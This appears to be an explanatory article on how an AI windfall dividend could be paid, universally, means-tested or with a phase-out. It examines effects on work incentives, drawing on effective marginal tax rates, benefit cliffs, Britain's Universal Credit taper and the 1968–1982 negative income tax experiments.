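# AI windfall dividends and work incentives: universal, means-tested and phase-out designs

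## What is an AI windfall dividend, and what trap should it avoid?

An AI windfall dividend is a payment to individuals out of unusually large gains from artificial intelligence. The money might come from a tax, an investment fund or a contract in which a company promises to share its profits. Many existing government programmes that give people cash or help with food, rent and health insurance pay less as a person earns more. A worker who relies on several of them can gain very little from a pay rise, and sometimes ends up poorer. Economists call this a poverty trap or welfare trap. A new dividend could worsen this trap or leave it unchanged, depending on who receives the money and on what terms.

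The case for sharing the gains from AI starts from unequal ownership. Most households live mainly on wages, while a small minority owns most company shares. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on an inequality scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If AI replaces workers, the labour share (the part of national income paid for human work) would fall, and more income would go to the owners of AI firms, data centres and robots. In the paper's model, labour keeps a stable share as long as some essential tasks require people, and that share drops towards zero only once machines can do them all.

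Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to tax AI companies would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The AI laboratories have floated their own plans, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog essay critical of a government AI fund.

### Three ways to pay it

If the dividend were $6,000 a year, a universal payment would give that amount to everyone in a defined population, whatever their income. A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or assets fall below a limit, such as $30,000 of earnings. A payment with a phase-out, or taper, shrinks gradually as income rises, for example by 20 cents for each extra dollar.

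| Yearly earnings | Universal | Below $30,000 only | 20% phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $15,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| $29,500 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| $30,500 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |

The guarantee is the amount paid to a person with no other income. The break-even income is the income at which a phased-out payment reaches zero. With a constant taper from the first dollar, it equals the guarantee divided by the phase-out rate, so a $6,000 guarantee with a 20% phase-out rate has a break-even income of $30,000. A government scheme of this shape is called a negative income tax. Real programmes often mix the designs, tapering the payment up to an income limit and paying nothing above it.

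The break-even income is the guarantee divided by the taper, so lowering the taper means changing one of the other two. With a $6,000 guarantee, halving the taper to 10% doubles the break-even income to $60,000, so many more people receive something and the total cost rises. Keeping the break-even income at $30,000 instead means cutting the guarantee to $3,000, which hurts the people with least. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, makes the same point about existing benefits: a government can lower a taper only by extending help further up the income scale, cutting help to poorer families or abolishing the benefit.

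### The effective marginal tax rate

Any of these payments would join a system of taxes and benefits already in place, so what matters to a worker is the combined result. The usual measure is the effective marginal tax rate. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets and legislation for the US Congress, defines it as the portion of an extra dollar of earnings that a worker pays in taxes or loses through lower benefits (CBO (2012) applied it to low- and moderate-income workers). As a formula:

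effective marginal tax rate = (change in taxes − change in benefits) / change in income

Benefits normally go down when income goes up, so the change in benefits is a negative number, and subtracting it raises the rate.

Suppose a single parent of two earns $20,000 and has the chance to earn $1,000 more. Payroll tax at 7.65% comes to $76.50. Her food assistance falls by 36 cents for each extra dollar, or $360. She also receives the earned income tax credit, a US credit that tops up low wages, and at her income it shrinks by about 21 cents per dollar, or $210. Her taxes have gone up by $76.50 and her benefits have gone down by $570:

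($76.50 + $570) / $1,000 = 64.65%

She keeps $353.50 of the $1,000. The example follows 2014 US rules. CBPP estimated that under those rules, a single parent of two earning between $17,830 and roughly $25,000 faced a combined rate of about 65%.

The 65% rate comes from two tapers applying to the same dollar. Each looks moderate by itself, and no law sets the combined rate. The phased-out dividend from the table raises it further. She receives $2,000 of the dividend at her old earnings and $1,800 at her new ones, so she loses another $200 of the raise. The effective rate rises to nearly 85%, and she keeps $153.50. The dividend leaves her better off overall, but she gains much less from the extra work than she would without it.

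Two neighbours on the same wage may face quite different effective marginal tax rates, because many factors determine how a rise in income affects a family's benefits, as the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Understanding benefit cliffs and marginal tax rates* explains. Published rates also differ in what they count. *Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, a page from ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, counts only lost benefits. *Helping People with Low Incomes Navigate Benefit Cliffs* (Chien, Hartig and Chamberlain, 2023) also includes taxes and the extra child care and transport costs of working longer hours. Anyone comparing two rates should check what each one includes.

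### Cliffs

A benefit cliff is an income level at which earning one more dollar ends all or much of a benefit. The dividend with a $30,000 limit has one. A worker earning $29,500 who gets a $1,000 raise pays $76.50 more in payroll tax and loses the entire $6,000, which leaves her $5,076.50 poorer. The effective marginal tax rate on that $1,000 is about 608%. Leaving income tax aside, every salary from $30,000 to about $36,500 leaves her with less than a salary of $29,999 would. She has good reason to turn down overtime or ask for fewer hours.

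Existing programmes have cliffs of this size. In the United States, people who buy their own health insurance can get a tax credit towards the premium, but only if their income is no more than four times the federal poverty level. A more generous formula removed that limit from 2021 and lapsed at the end of 2025. *A Steep Subsidy Cliff Looms for Older Middle-Income Enrollees* (2025), by the health policy research organisation KFF, estimates that a 60-year-old without the more generous credit would pay $6,175 a year in premiums on an income of $62,000 and $14,931 on $64,000. Earning the extra $2,000 would raise that person's premiums by $8,756.

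The definition of "cliff" also varies. ASPE uses the word only when the lost benefit equals or exceeds the raise that triggered the loss. By that definition, a worker who gets a $1,000 raise and loses a $400 benefit has not hit a cliff, even if one extra dollar of income ended the whole benefit.

### Taking a job at all

Someone out of work usually has to choose between a whole job and no job, rather than whether to earn one more dollar. The relevant measure is therefore the participation tax rate, the share of total earnings that a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits on moving from no work into a job. It equals one minus the gain in net income from working divided by gross earnings. The OECD's data series *Benefits and wages* (2023) applies this measure to jobless people whose families claim a guaranteed minimum income.

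The same family can face a negative participation tax rate and a high marginal tax rate. CBPP gives the example of an unemployed mother of two who takes a job paying $12,000. She gains $4,800 from the earned income credit and $1,350 from the child tax credit, loses $612 of food assistance and pays $918 in payroll tax. Her family's income rises by more than $16,600, so her participation tax rate is nearly minus 40%. If her earnings later reach $20,000, she will face the 65% rate on each further dollar. In Britain, a job that barely pays better than benefits is called an "unemployment trap", and a raise that barely increases income is called a "poverty trap".

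The dividend designs also differ in how much they add to the participation tax rate. The universal payment adds nothing, because she keeps it whether or not she works. The 20% phase-out adds 20 percentage points on any job up to the break-even income. The version with a limit adds nothing for a $15,000 job and about 19 points for a $32,000 job, so it mostly weakens the incentive to work for people near the limit.

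### Income effect and substitution effect

A payment can change how much people work in two ways, and most disputes about dividends are over which one applies. The income effect is the change in work that comes from being richer when the reward for an extra hour stays the same. The substitution effect is the change in work that comes from a different reward for an extra hour, with living standard held constant. CBO (2026) uses both effects to estimate how tax changes affect hours worked.

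The universal $6,000 a year could have an income effect on a warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour. She would still earn $20 for each hour she works, but she could work 300 fewer hours a year, nearly six a week, and have as much money as before, so she might drop her Saturday shift. If she cuts her earnings by $600 a year, her marginal propensity to earn, meaning the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income, is −0.1.

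Her colleague earns exactly $30,000 at the same hourly wage, and their country has chosen the phased-out dividend instead. That is the break-even income, so he receives no dividend and is no richer than before. But if he works an hour less, he loses $20 of pay and gets $4 of dividend, so an hour off now costs him $16 instead of $20. If he takes more time off for that reason, the change is purely a substitution effect.

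Most policies have both effects. With an ordinary tax increase they work in opposite directions, because an hour of work pays less, which discourages it, but people are also poorer, which pushes them to work more. With a phased-out benefit both effects discourage work, because recipients are richer and an hour pays less. This is the main reason to be wary of tapers. CBO's *Labor Market Effects of the Affordable Care Act* (2014) drew this contrast for the health insurance subsidies described above. Bart, Falk and Mok (2026), in *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act*, describe the two effects in terms a legislator can act on. A policy changes the resources of people who are not working, and it changes what people who do work get for another hour after taxes and benefits. In a dividend, the guarantee sets the first and the taper sets the second.

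Economists worry more about the substitution effect than the income effect. The warehouse worker who drops a shift has compared her free time with her full pay and preferred the time. Her colleague compares his free time with only $16 an hour, so he may give up an hour of work worth $20 to his employer for free time worth only $17 to him. The $3 difference is a loss that benefits no one. The income effect still reduces tax revenue, so a budget office has to count both.

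### The payment, the tax behind it, and who gets the money

Considering only the payment itself, a universal dividend looks best for work incentives because it has an income effect and no taper. But its funding may also discourage work. CBO explained in 2014 that a phase-out raises marginal tax rates for the people who receive a subsidy, while a subsidy without a phase-out requires a much larger tax increase. If a tax on wages pays for the dividend, the warehouse worker gets her $6,000 but keeps less of each $20 she earns.

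Supporters of an AI dividend hope to fund it from a better source, the profit from AI. Part of that profit may be economic rent, a return above what was needed to attract the investment. A tax on rent leaves the investment worth making, but a tax that cuts into the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, deters some of it. Alternatively, a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public's benefit, could own shares and pay dividends from their earnings. Growiec and colleagues warn that capital owners have an incentive to move their capital abroad if countries tax it without coordinating. They also note that an equal payment does not by itself change the dollar gaps between rich and poor, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it.

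A dividend with good work incentives can still fail to reach the people who need it. In 2014, according to CBPP, only about a quarter of eligible low-income families received housing assistance, and one in six eligible children in low-income working families got help with child care, largely because funding was limited. A test of last year's income also misses people who lost their jobs last month. A universal payment avoids both problems, but it also sends $6,000 to people on high salaries. Even then, a poor family may not keep it all. If a food programme counts the dividend as income and withdraws 30 cents of aid per dollar, the family is left with $4,200 of its $6,000. The law can prevent this with an income disregard, a rule that other programmes do not count the payment when they decide eligibility.

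## How high are marginal tax rates in existing benefits, and do people respond to them?

To estimate how many people face a rate like the single parent's 65%, researchers take survey data on thousands of households, simulate a small raise for each one, and recalculate its taxes and benefits. Estimates of the marginal rate for low-paid Americans range from 14% to more than 50%, because researchers study different groups, count different programmes and make different assumptions about which benefits people receive.

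### What low-paid workers face

In a 2012 study, CBO estimated that low- and moderate-income workers faced an average marginal tax rate of 30% that year and expected it to reach 35% by 2014. The estimates counted federal and state income taxes, federal payroll taxes and food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). CBO later estimated a rate of 31% for 2016, mostly from federal income and payroll taxes, which is listed in its *Poverty and Income Security*.

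CBPP's *It Pays to Work* gives median marginal tax rates from the 2016 estimates: 14% for workers earning less than half the federal poverty line, 24% for those earning between half the line and the line itself, and 34% for those earning between the line and one and a half times the line. (The poverty line is an official income threshold, $27,320 a year for a family of three in 2026.) The poorest workers face the lowest rates because their earned income credit is still growing as they earn more, which offsets much of what they lose elsewhere.

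Some workers face much higher rates. Among workers between 50% and 150% of the poverty line, more than one in ten faced a rate above 50%, according to RealClearPolicy's *How We Tax the Poor* (2015), which drew on the same CBO report. Only 1.1% of taxpayers earning less than 450% of the poverty line faced rates of 80% or more. CBO left out housing aid and cash welfare, and including them would have made that group somewhat larger. It also counted the employer's half of payroll tax, which raised the measured rates. Most economists think employers pass their half on as lower wages, but it doesn't appear on payslips, so CBPP reasonably argues that few workers consider it when deciding on a raise.

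Families with children have more benefits to lose. In its 2019 series, ASPE found a median rate of 51% for households with children just above the poverty line. About 7% of households on cash welfare (Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, or TANF), or about 100,000 households, faced rates of 70% or more. ASPE (2021) also estimated that about 600,000 children live in low-income households where a raise would leave the family poorer or no better off. CBO's median for workers just above the line is lower partly because it includes people without children, who receive little help.

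### Adding the later years

A raise can also change a person's taxes and benefits in later years. If she saves part of it, the savings produce taxable income, and they may put her over the asset limit of some benefit. Altig, Auerbach and colleagues (2020), in *The Marginal Net Taxation of Americans’ Labor Supply*, therefore calculated a lifetime rate:

lifetime marginal tax rate = present value of (extra taxes − change in benefits), now and later / extra earnings now

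The researchers used a program that contains the major federal and state taxes and benefits to simulate a $1,000 increase in earnings for each household head in the Federal Reserve's 2019 Survey of Consumer Finances. The survey's public files don't include each household's state, so the researchers ran the program for every state and Washington, DC, and weighted the results. They also estimated which benefits each household actually receives.

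The median lifetime marginal tax rate for working-age Americans was 43.1%, compared with 33.3% for the current year. In the poorest fifth, ranked by lifetime resources, the median was 37.5% over a lifetime and 29.7% for the current year. The lifetime median in the top 1% was 57.9%, so the typical poor household faces a lower rate than the typical rich one. But rates vary far more within the poorest fifth.

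| Estimate | Group | Typical rate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBPP, from CBO's 2016 figures | Workers at 100–150% of poverty line | 34% | No figure for this band |
| ASPE, 2019 | Households with children just above poverty line | 51% | No figure for this band |
| Altig and colleagues, current year | Poorest fifth | 29.7% | One in ten above 58.8% |
| Altig and colleagues, lifetime | Poorest fifth | 37.5% | One in ten above 69.8%, one in twenty above 100% |

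Extreme marginal tax rates for low earners often come from losing several benefits at once. If an Idaho couple with three children earned another $1,000, they would pass an eligibility limit and lose all $6,489 of their food assistance, along with $1,396 of other benefits. Their lifetime marginal tax rate is 653%.

Lifetime rates are a good measure of how much people lose to taxes and reduced benefits when they earn more, but they are a poor guide to behaviour, for which the current-year rate matters more. One Ohio couple in the study has a lifetime rate of −337% because earning more now reduces their food assistance, so they save less and then qualify for more support in old age. Hardly anyone could foresee that, let alone plan their working hours around it.

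### One family under 2026 rules

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes calculators, called CLIFF, that work out a family's financial position at each level of pay. The bank's *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) measures net financial resources, which are income plus benefits, minus taxes and expenses. The same kind of calculation shows where the high marginal tax rates come from.

Suppose a single mother has two young children and lives in a state such as Missouri, which has expanded Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and keeps the federal income limit for food assistance. Her rent and utilities cost $1,400 a month, she has no childcare bill, and her employer offers no health insurance. The table uses federal rules as of spring 2026, leaves out state income tax and rounds to the nearest $10.

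| Earnings | Payroll tax | Earned income credit | Child tax credit, less income tax | Food assistance | Health premium | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −$2,300 | $6,030 | $3,400 | $4,790 | $0 | $41,920 |
| $34,000 | −$2,600 | $5,190 | $3,400 | $3,350 | $0 | $43,340 |
| $35,000 | −$2,680 | $4,980 | $3,320 | $0 | $0 | $40,620 |
| $38,000 | −$2,910 | $4,340 | $3,020 | $0 | −$1,420 | $41,030 |
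| $43,000 | −$3,290 | $3,290 | $2,490 | $0 | −$2,040 | $43,450 |

From $30,000 to $34,000, she keeps about 35 cents of each extra dollar. She loses the rest to payroll tax and to reductions in her food assistance and earned income credit. The same three overlapped under the 2014 rules, but the overlap now starts at higher pay. The child tax credit covers her income tax over this range.

At about $34,650 she reaches 130% of the poverty line, the federal limit for food assistance, and loses her remaining food assistance. Earning $35,000 instead of $34,000 leaves her $2,720 poorer. At about $37,700, or 138% of the line, she loses Medicaid, though her children generally keep public cover. She can then buy a subsidised private plan for about $1,420 a year. At $38,000 she has nearly $900 less to spend than at $30,000, and she must earn about $43,000 to have as much as she did at $34,000.

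Many states have raised the income limit for food assistance. There, her benefit would taper to zero near $43,000, with no drop at $34,650, but the taper would overlap with more of her other benefits' phase-outs. Above about $34,150 she would lose about 75 cents of each extra dollar, and after losing Medicaid about 87 cents, since her insurance premium also rises with her income. Removing a cliff can therefore still leave workers on what the Atlanta Fed calls a benefits plateau, where lost benefits cancel most of the gain from earning more.

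Losing childcare help can produce a bigger loss than any in the table. Federal rules end eligibility at 85% of a state's median income, and states set their own limits and fees below that. In *Public benefits 'cliffs' can trap low-wage workers, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026), Stephen Roll describes a mother of two in the city whose pay rises from $31 to $33 an hour. She earns $4,160 more but loses nearly $15,000 of childcare benefits, leaving her more than $10,000 worse off. Roll adds that a St. Louis mother drawing a common set of benefits could go from earning $34,000 to $80,000 without her family gaining anything. *Families Emerging From Poverty* (2025), a presentation by the National Center for Children in Poverty, describes a smaller loss for a family of four in New Mexico. If the family starts at the poverty line and earns $30,000 more, it keeps $5,000 of it,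 an effective tax rate of about 83% on the increase.

### The health insurance cliff in 2026

The subsidy cliff for private health insurance, which returned at the start of 2026, affects people with much higher incomes. The House had passed an extension of the more generous formula in December 2025, but the bill did not advance in the Senate, according to *Marketplace ‘subsidy cliff’ returned for 2026 and future years*. Hundreds of thousands of people with incomes above four times the poverty line then lost their subsidies. For a family of three, the 2026 limit is $106,600, which is four times the previous year's poverty line.

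The subsidy equals the price of a standard plan minus a set share of income, which is 9.96% for people just under the limit. Insurers charge older people more, so the 60-year-old in KFF's example has a large subsidy just under the limit and would lose it by crossing. A buyer in her twenties with a $5,000 premium and a $62,000 income is expected to pay up to $6,175, so she gets no subsidy and faces no cliff.

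The end of the more generous formula also raised premiums for people well below the limit. CBPP (2025) projected that a family of four on $70,000 could pay $3,182 more a year. The change also created the $1,420 step the single mother faces when she loses Medicaid. Under the more generous formula, people with incomes up to 150% of the poverty line could get a standard plan with no premium, so those who left Medicaid at 138% did not have to pay one.

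### Few families draw every benefit

Calculators and worked examples assume that families claim every benefit they can. Many don't, because they do not apply or because the money runs out. Altig and colleagues put the share of eligible people who receive food assistance at 67.6%, compared with 24.9% for cash welfare and childcare subsidies and 11.3% for housing vouchers. A family without a housing voucher cannot lose one by earning more, so a calculation that includes the voucher can overstate the family's marginal tax rate.

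Measured rates are much lower because not every eligible household draws every benefit. If they all did, the median current-year rate in the poorest fifth would be 40.3% instead of 29.7%, and 15% of those households would face rates above 75%. CBPP calculated that about 3% of single mothers of two with earnings below 150% of the poverty line faced the rates of 80% or 90% that some politicians have described as normal. To face such rates, a mother had to receive the earned income credit, food assistance and either cash welfare or housing aid, and earn an amount at which all of them were shrinking.

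Low take-up means that some people face lower marginal tax rates in practice than on paper, but it also leaves them with less money. If the tax office paid a tapered windfall dividend automatically, nearly everyone entitled to it would get it, so nearly everyone in the taper range would face the higher rate.

How much a family gains from taking a job also varies widely. CBPP calculated that in 2015 a single mother of two with only food assistance and Medicaid would raise her family's net income from $6,132 to $25,882 by taking a full-time job at the minimum wage. Altig and colleagues looked at non-working people of all family types, including people without children, who get only a small earned income credit. In the poorest fifth, the median person would lose 34.8% of the pay from a $15,000 part-time job to current taxes and lost benefits, and 44% of the pay from a $30,000 full-time job.

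### Britain's single taper

Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people in Britain, was meant to stop the tapers of different benefits from adding up. It replaced six benefits and tax credits with one monthly payment and one taper. Since November 2021 the taper has been 55%, down from 65% when the system began, so the payment falls by 55p for each extra pound of after-tax earnings. Parents and people with a health condition that limits their work can earn a set amount, the work allowance, before the taper applies.

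The old system could take nearly everything. A worker who paid 32% in income tax and national insurance, and whose tax credits fell by 41 pence per pound, had 27 pence left. Housing and council tax benefits then took 85% of the 27 pence, which left about 4. The marginal rate was 96%. Under Universal Credit, a worker who pays 20% income tax and 8% national insurance keeps 72 pence, and the taper takes 55% of that:

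1 − (0.72 × 0.45) = 67.6%

That is much lower than 96%, but still slightly higher than the 65% rate the American mother faces over one range of earnings. Merging the benefits removed the worst combinations, but the government kept the taper fairly high to limit the cost. Council tax support stayed outside the system, and where a council withdraws it at 20 pence per pound, the rate rises to about 74%. A savings cliff also remains, because households with more than £16,000 in savings normally get nothing.

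In 2017 the Department for Work and Pensions compared unemployed people on Universal Credit with similar people on the old unemployment benefit. The Universal Credit group was about 4 percentage points more likely to have worked within six months. The new system also changed the job-search rules and kept people on the same claim after they found work, so the taper may have contributed little to the difference. The comparison covers only new, mostly single, jobless claimants, so it doesn't show whether parents already in work raised their hours.

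### Do workers hold back?

Roll, Miller and Despard (2025), in *The Impact of Benefits Cliffs and Asset Limits on Low-Wage Workers*, surveyed 2,511 US workers with incomes below 250% of the poverty line in late 2023. Of the 1,174 who received a public benefit, 21.8% reported doing something to stay eligible. The most common step was refusing extra hours (11.1%). Others kept their savings below a limit (9.1%), turned down a raise or promotion (8.4%), refused a job offer (8.3%), or avoided marriage or otherwise changed their family arrangements (7.6%). WashU puts the total at roughly 4 million workers.

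About a quarter of TANF recipients in the survey had acted to keep that benefit, but only 4.8% of people with childcare help had, although childcare has the steepest cliff in many calculations. Few families may ever get close to that cliff. When ASPE simulated a $2,000 raise for households with childcare subsidies, only 3% lost the whole subsidy. Some programmes had only a few dozen recipients in the survey, so their individual percentages are uncertain.

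A survey like this records what people believe they did and why, but it cannot establish how much they would have earned otherwise. Part of the total also concerns savings and marriage, which a taper on earnings would affect less directly. Tax records allow a more rigorous test.

Emmanuel Saez used them in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010). A kink is an income at which the marginal tax rate jumps, such as the point where a taper begins. Someone who would have earned slightly more than that has less reason to go past it, so if people respond, an unusual number of them should earn almost exactly the kink amount. The size of the pile reveals the strength of the response:

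Δz / z* ≈ e × (t₁ − t₀) / (1 − t₀)

Here z* is the income at the kink, and t₀ and t₁ are the tax rates below and above it. People who would otherwise have earned up to Δz above the kink move down to it. The elasticity, e, is the percentage change in earnings when the share a worker keeps of an extra dollar changes by 1%. The earned income credit starts to shrink at $23,890 for a single parent in 2026. With payroll tax at 7.65% below that point and an elasticity of 0.25, everyone who would have earned between $23,890 and about $25,250 should earn $23,890 instead, which would show up clearly on a graph of earnings.

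Saez looked at US tax returns from 1960 to 2004 and found no bunching of taxpayers at the income where the earned income tax credit starts to shrink. He did find bunching at the lower income where the credit stops growing, but only among the self-employed, who can choose what income to report. A simple model of tax evasion could account for this bunching.

This is good evidence that employees do not adjust their earnings precisely to the tax schedule, but weaker evidence that tapers have no effect, because most employees cannot choose to earn exactly $23,890. A worker who refuses a weekend shift because of a taper may still earn hundreds of dollars more or less than that, so bunching analysis would miss her response. It would also miss decisions about whether to work.

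Cliffs allow a stronger test, since people with incomes just above a cliff would be better off earning less. The dividend with a $30,000 limit had this effect on incomes from $30,000 to about $36,500. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied a similar situation in Pakistan in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013). Pakistan's income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and the rate rose at each threshold, so earning one rupee over a threshold raised the tax on all of it. A taxpayer who knew the rules and could adjust freely would never report an income just above a threshold, because a lower one would leave more money after tax and require less work.

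Many taxpayers bunched just below the thresholds, but most of those in the worst ranges stayed there, even though they would have gained by earning less. Kleven and Waseem used the share who stayed to measure how much ignorance, habit and inflexible jobs limit the response, and concluded that it would be considerably larger without them. People may therefore respond little to a cliff even when they strongly want to avoid it.

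### Replacing a cliff with a taper

Two governments replaced a benefit cliff with a gradual taper, as most reformers recommend, and got different results. Under normal US disability insurance rules, recipients can try working for a limited time without losing benefits. After that, they lose the whole monthly payment if they earn more than a limit, which was $1,000 a month for most recipients in 2011. That year, the Social Security Administration began a trial called the Benefit Offset National Demonstration (BOND), which instead reduced benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above the limit, with both earnings and the limit calculated over the year. It randomly assigned nearly a million recipients in ten areas to the taper or the old rules.

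The final evaluation, by Gubits and colleagues in 2018, found no detectable increase in average earnings among the people offered the taper, and the government paid out more in benefits. Part of the reason is that a taper encourages people who had stayed just under the limit to earn more, but gives less reason to work to people who would have earned well above it and given up the benefit, because they now keep part of it. Most recipients were also not working, and many did not understand the offer.

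Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad found a much larger response in Norway, in *How Financial Incentives Induce Disability Insurance Recipients to Return to Work* (2014). From 2005, the Norwegian government reduced some recipients' benefits by only about 60 kroner for every 100 kroner they earned above a limit. Only people who had entered the programme before January 2004 qualified. Those admitted just before and just after that date were much alike, so comparing them comes close to a random trial. After three years, the reform had raised employment among recipients aged 18 to 49 by about 8.5 percentage points, but it had no clear effect on those over 50. It also increased the younger recipients' income and reduced the programme's cost.

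US rules admit only people who can do very little paid work, so fewer US recipients than Norwegian ones may have been able to respond. The Norwegian result comes from people admitted around a single date, and it depends on the younger group. The evidence suggests that replacing a cliff with a taper raises work when many people near the cliff can work more and know the rule has changed. It does not justify promising that a taper will pay for itself.

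### Losing and gaining health insurance

Medicaid has an income limit, so it gives people a reason to keep their earnings low. It can also reduce work more directly, because people who get insurance from the government don't need a job that provides it. In 2005 Tennessee ended an expansion of its programme, and about 170,000 adults lost their cover. In *Public Health Insurance, Labor Supply, and Employment Lock* (2014), Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo compared Tennessee with other southern states before and after the cut, and people more exposed to it with people less exposed. Job searches rose at once and employment rose steadily afterwards, mostly in jobs of at least 20 hours a week that came with insurance. Garthwaite and his colleagues concluded that public cover had allowed many people to stay out of work.

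In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid. Katherine Baicker and colleagues compared winners and losers in *The Impact of Medicaid on Labor Market Activity and Program Participation* (2014) and found that Medicaid had no significant effect on employment or earnings in the following year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in employment of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.2, which rules out an effect as large as the Tennessee study implies, at least for people like those in Oregon.

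The Oregon lottery was for uninsured adults below the poverty line, many of whom had little chance of getting a job with health insurance, whereas Tennessee had covered people on higher incomes, who could find such a job more easily. The Tennessee result is also less secure, because it comes from a comparison between states rather than a lottery. Thomas DeLeire (2018) followed the same people over time in a different survey and found no increase in employment in Tennessee after the cut. For a dividend, the lottery deserves more weight, though it measures the effect of gaining insurance and provides little evidence about the income limit itself.

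### Why the response is smaller than the rates suggest

ASPE (2023) reports that many people on benefits do not understand how a change in earnings affects their overall income, so it built a calculator. No official letter shows the stacked rate of 65%, and a worker sees its parts at different times. Payroll tax comes out of each pay cheque, food assistance changes after she reports the raise, and her tax credit arrives the following year. People may therefore respond to the part they notice rather than to the full rate.

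Hours are often fixed as well. CBPP says that many low-wage workers cannot change their schedules without risking their jobs, and that a promotion may be worth taking for the sake of later pay. It also cites a research review that found the safety net's effect on work too small to offset much of its effect on poverty. CBPP defends these programmes, but the evidence on employees' bunching is consistent with this.

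Fear of losing benefits can instead lead people to limit their earnings. ASPE held nine focus groups with working parents in 2021 and identified a chain of risks: a raise reduces the benefit, the extra pay may then disappear, the family may be unable to get the benefit back, and the children may go without. A parent with irregular shifts can therefore sensibly refuse a raise even if her marginal rate is modest. Roll and colleagues cite research showing that cash welfare recipients often thought asset limits were much stricter than they were, and saved less as a result. Misunderstanding can thus make people ignore a real cliff or avoid an imaginary one. The Atlanta Fed lists the effect of perceived cliffs as an unsettled research question.

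These obstacles are also a reason for caution about the estimates of lost output. Altig and colleagues calculate that removing the differences in marginal tax rates between similar households could produce efficiency gains of up to 24.1% of labour income in the poorest fifth. They measured incentives and left people's actual responses for later research. If half of those households don't know their rate or can't change their hours, the gain would be smaller.

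A windfall dividend could weaken the obstacles that keep people from responding to marginal tax rates. It would have one well-publicised limit or taper, and millions of people would hear about it at the same time. Workers who cannot change their hours this month can choose a different job in a few years. The small responses to today's obscure mix of programmes are therefore a reason to doubt that people would leave work en masse, but they are weak evidence that a 50% taper on a national payment would be harmless. In existing programmes, the guarantee, the taper and the job-search rules also usually change together, whereas the income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982 varied the guarantee and the taper separately.

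## What did the income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982 find?

The income maintenance experiments tested a negative income tax, which is a guaranteed income that falls at a constant rate as earnings rise. The US government ran four between 1968 and 1982, and Canada ran a fifth, called Mincome, in Manitoba in the 1970s. Researchers chose families at random to receive payments for several years and compared them with similar families who were not offered payments.

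The Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's anti-poverty programmes, called for a national negative income tax in 1965. It could not persuade the president to propose one, so it decided to pay for a trial to test whether the idea was workable, according to a history quoted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978). The main fear was that people would stop working.

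### Who took part, and on what terms

Gary Burtless's *The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income* (1986) sets out the terms of the four American trials. The guarantees are expressed as percentages of the official poverty line.

| Trial | Years | Families | Guarantee | Phase-out rate | Length of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | 50–125% | 30–70% | 3 years |
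| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | 50–100% | 30–70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% | 3 years |
| Seattle and Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | 92–135% | 50–80% | 3 or 5 years for most |

The New Jersey trial enrolled only two-parent families with incomes below 150% of the poverty line. The rural trial had the same income limit but included a few single parents. In Gary, all the families were black, and single mothers headed 59% of them. The Seattle-Denver trial was larger than the other three combined and paid more. It enrolled black, white and Hispanic families with incomes up to 325% of the poverty line.

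Mincome had two main sites. In Winnipeg, researchers picked 1,200 low-income households at random, according to the Canadian Museum for Human Rights' *Manitoba's Mincome experiment*. In Dauphin, a town of just under 9,000 people, every resident could join. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) puts the Dauphin guarantee at $19,500 for a family of four, in 2014 Canadian dollars, with a 50% phase-out. The guarantee was about half the median household income. The payments ran from 1975 to 1977.

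*The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) describes a typical Seattle-Denver offer, with a guarantee of $22,200 (in 2013 dollars) and a 50% phase-out. If a family earned $10,000, it would lose $5,000 of the payment and end up with $27,200. The government refunded the family's income taxes up to about the break-even income and deducted nearly all other benefits in full from the payment. Tapers therefore did not add together as they do for the single parent in the 65% example, and the rate a family actually faced was close to its assigned rate.

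### Why researchers varied both the guarantee and the taper

If two groups of families have the same taper but one has a guarantee $2,000 higher, an extra hour of work pays both groups the same, so the difference in how much they work is an income effect. Changing the taper alters both the reward for work and the family's income. If the family earning $10,000 faces a 70% taper instead of 50%, it keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which discourages work. Its payment also falls from $17,200 to $15,200, which encourages work. Researchers can use the comparison between guarantees to estimate the response to losing $2,000, subtract that from the total response, and treat the rest as the substitution effect.

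Michael Keeley and colleagues did this for Seattle and Denver in 1978 with an equation of roughly this form:

change in hours = b₁ × (change in after-tax hourly wage) + b₂ × (change in after-tax income) + other factors

Economists expect b₁ to be positive and b₂ to be negative. Burtless averaged the estimates from all four American trials and expressed them as elasticities. For husbands, the substitution elasticity was about 0.09 and the income elasticity about −0.11. If a plan cut a husband's take-home pay per hour by 30% and raised his income by 25%, he would work about 5.5% less, and each effect would account for about half of the reduction. For single mothers, the elasticities were about 0.14 and −0.18.

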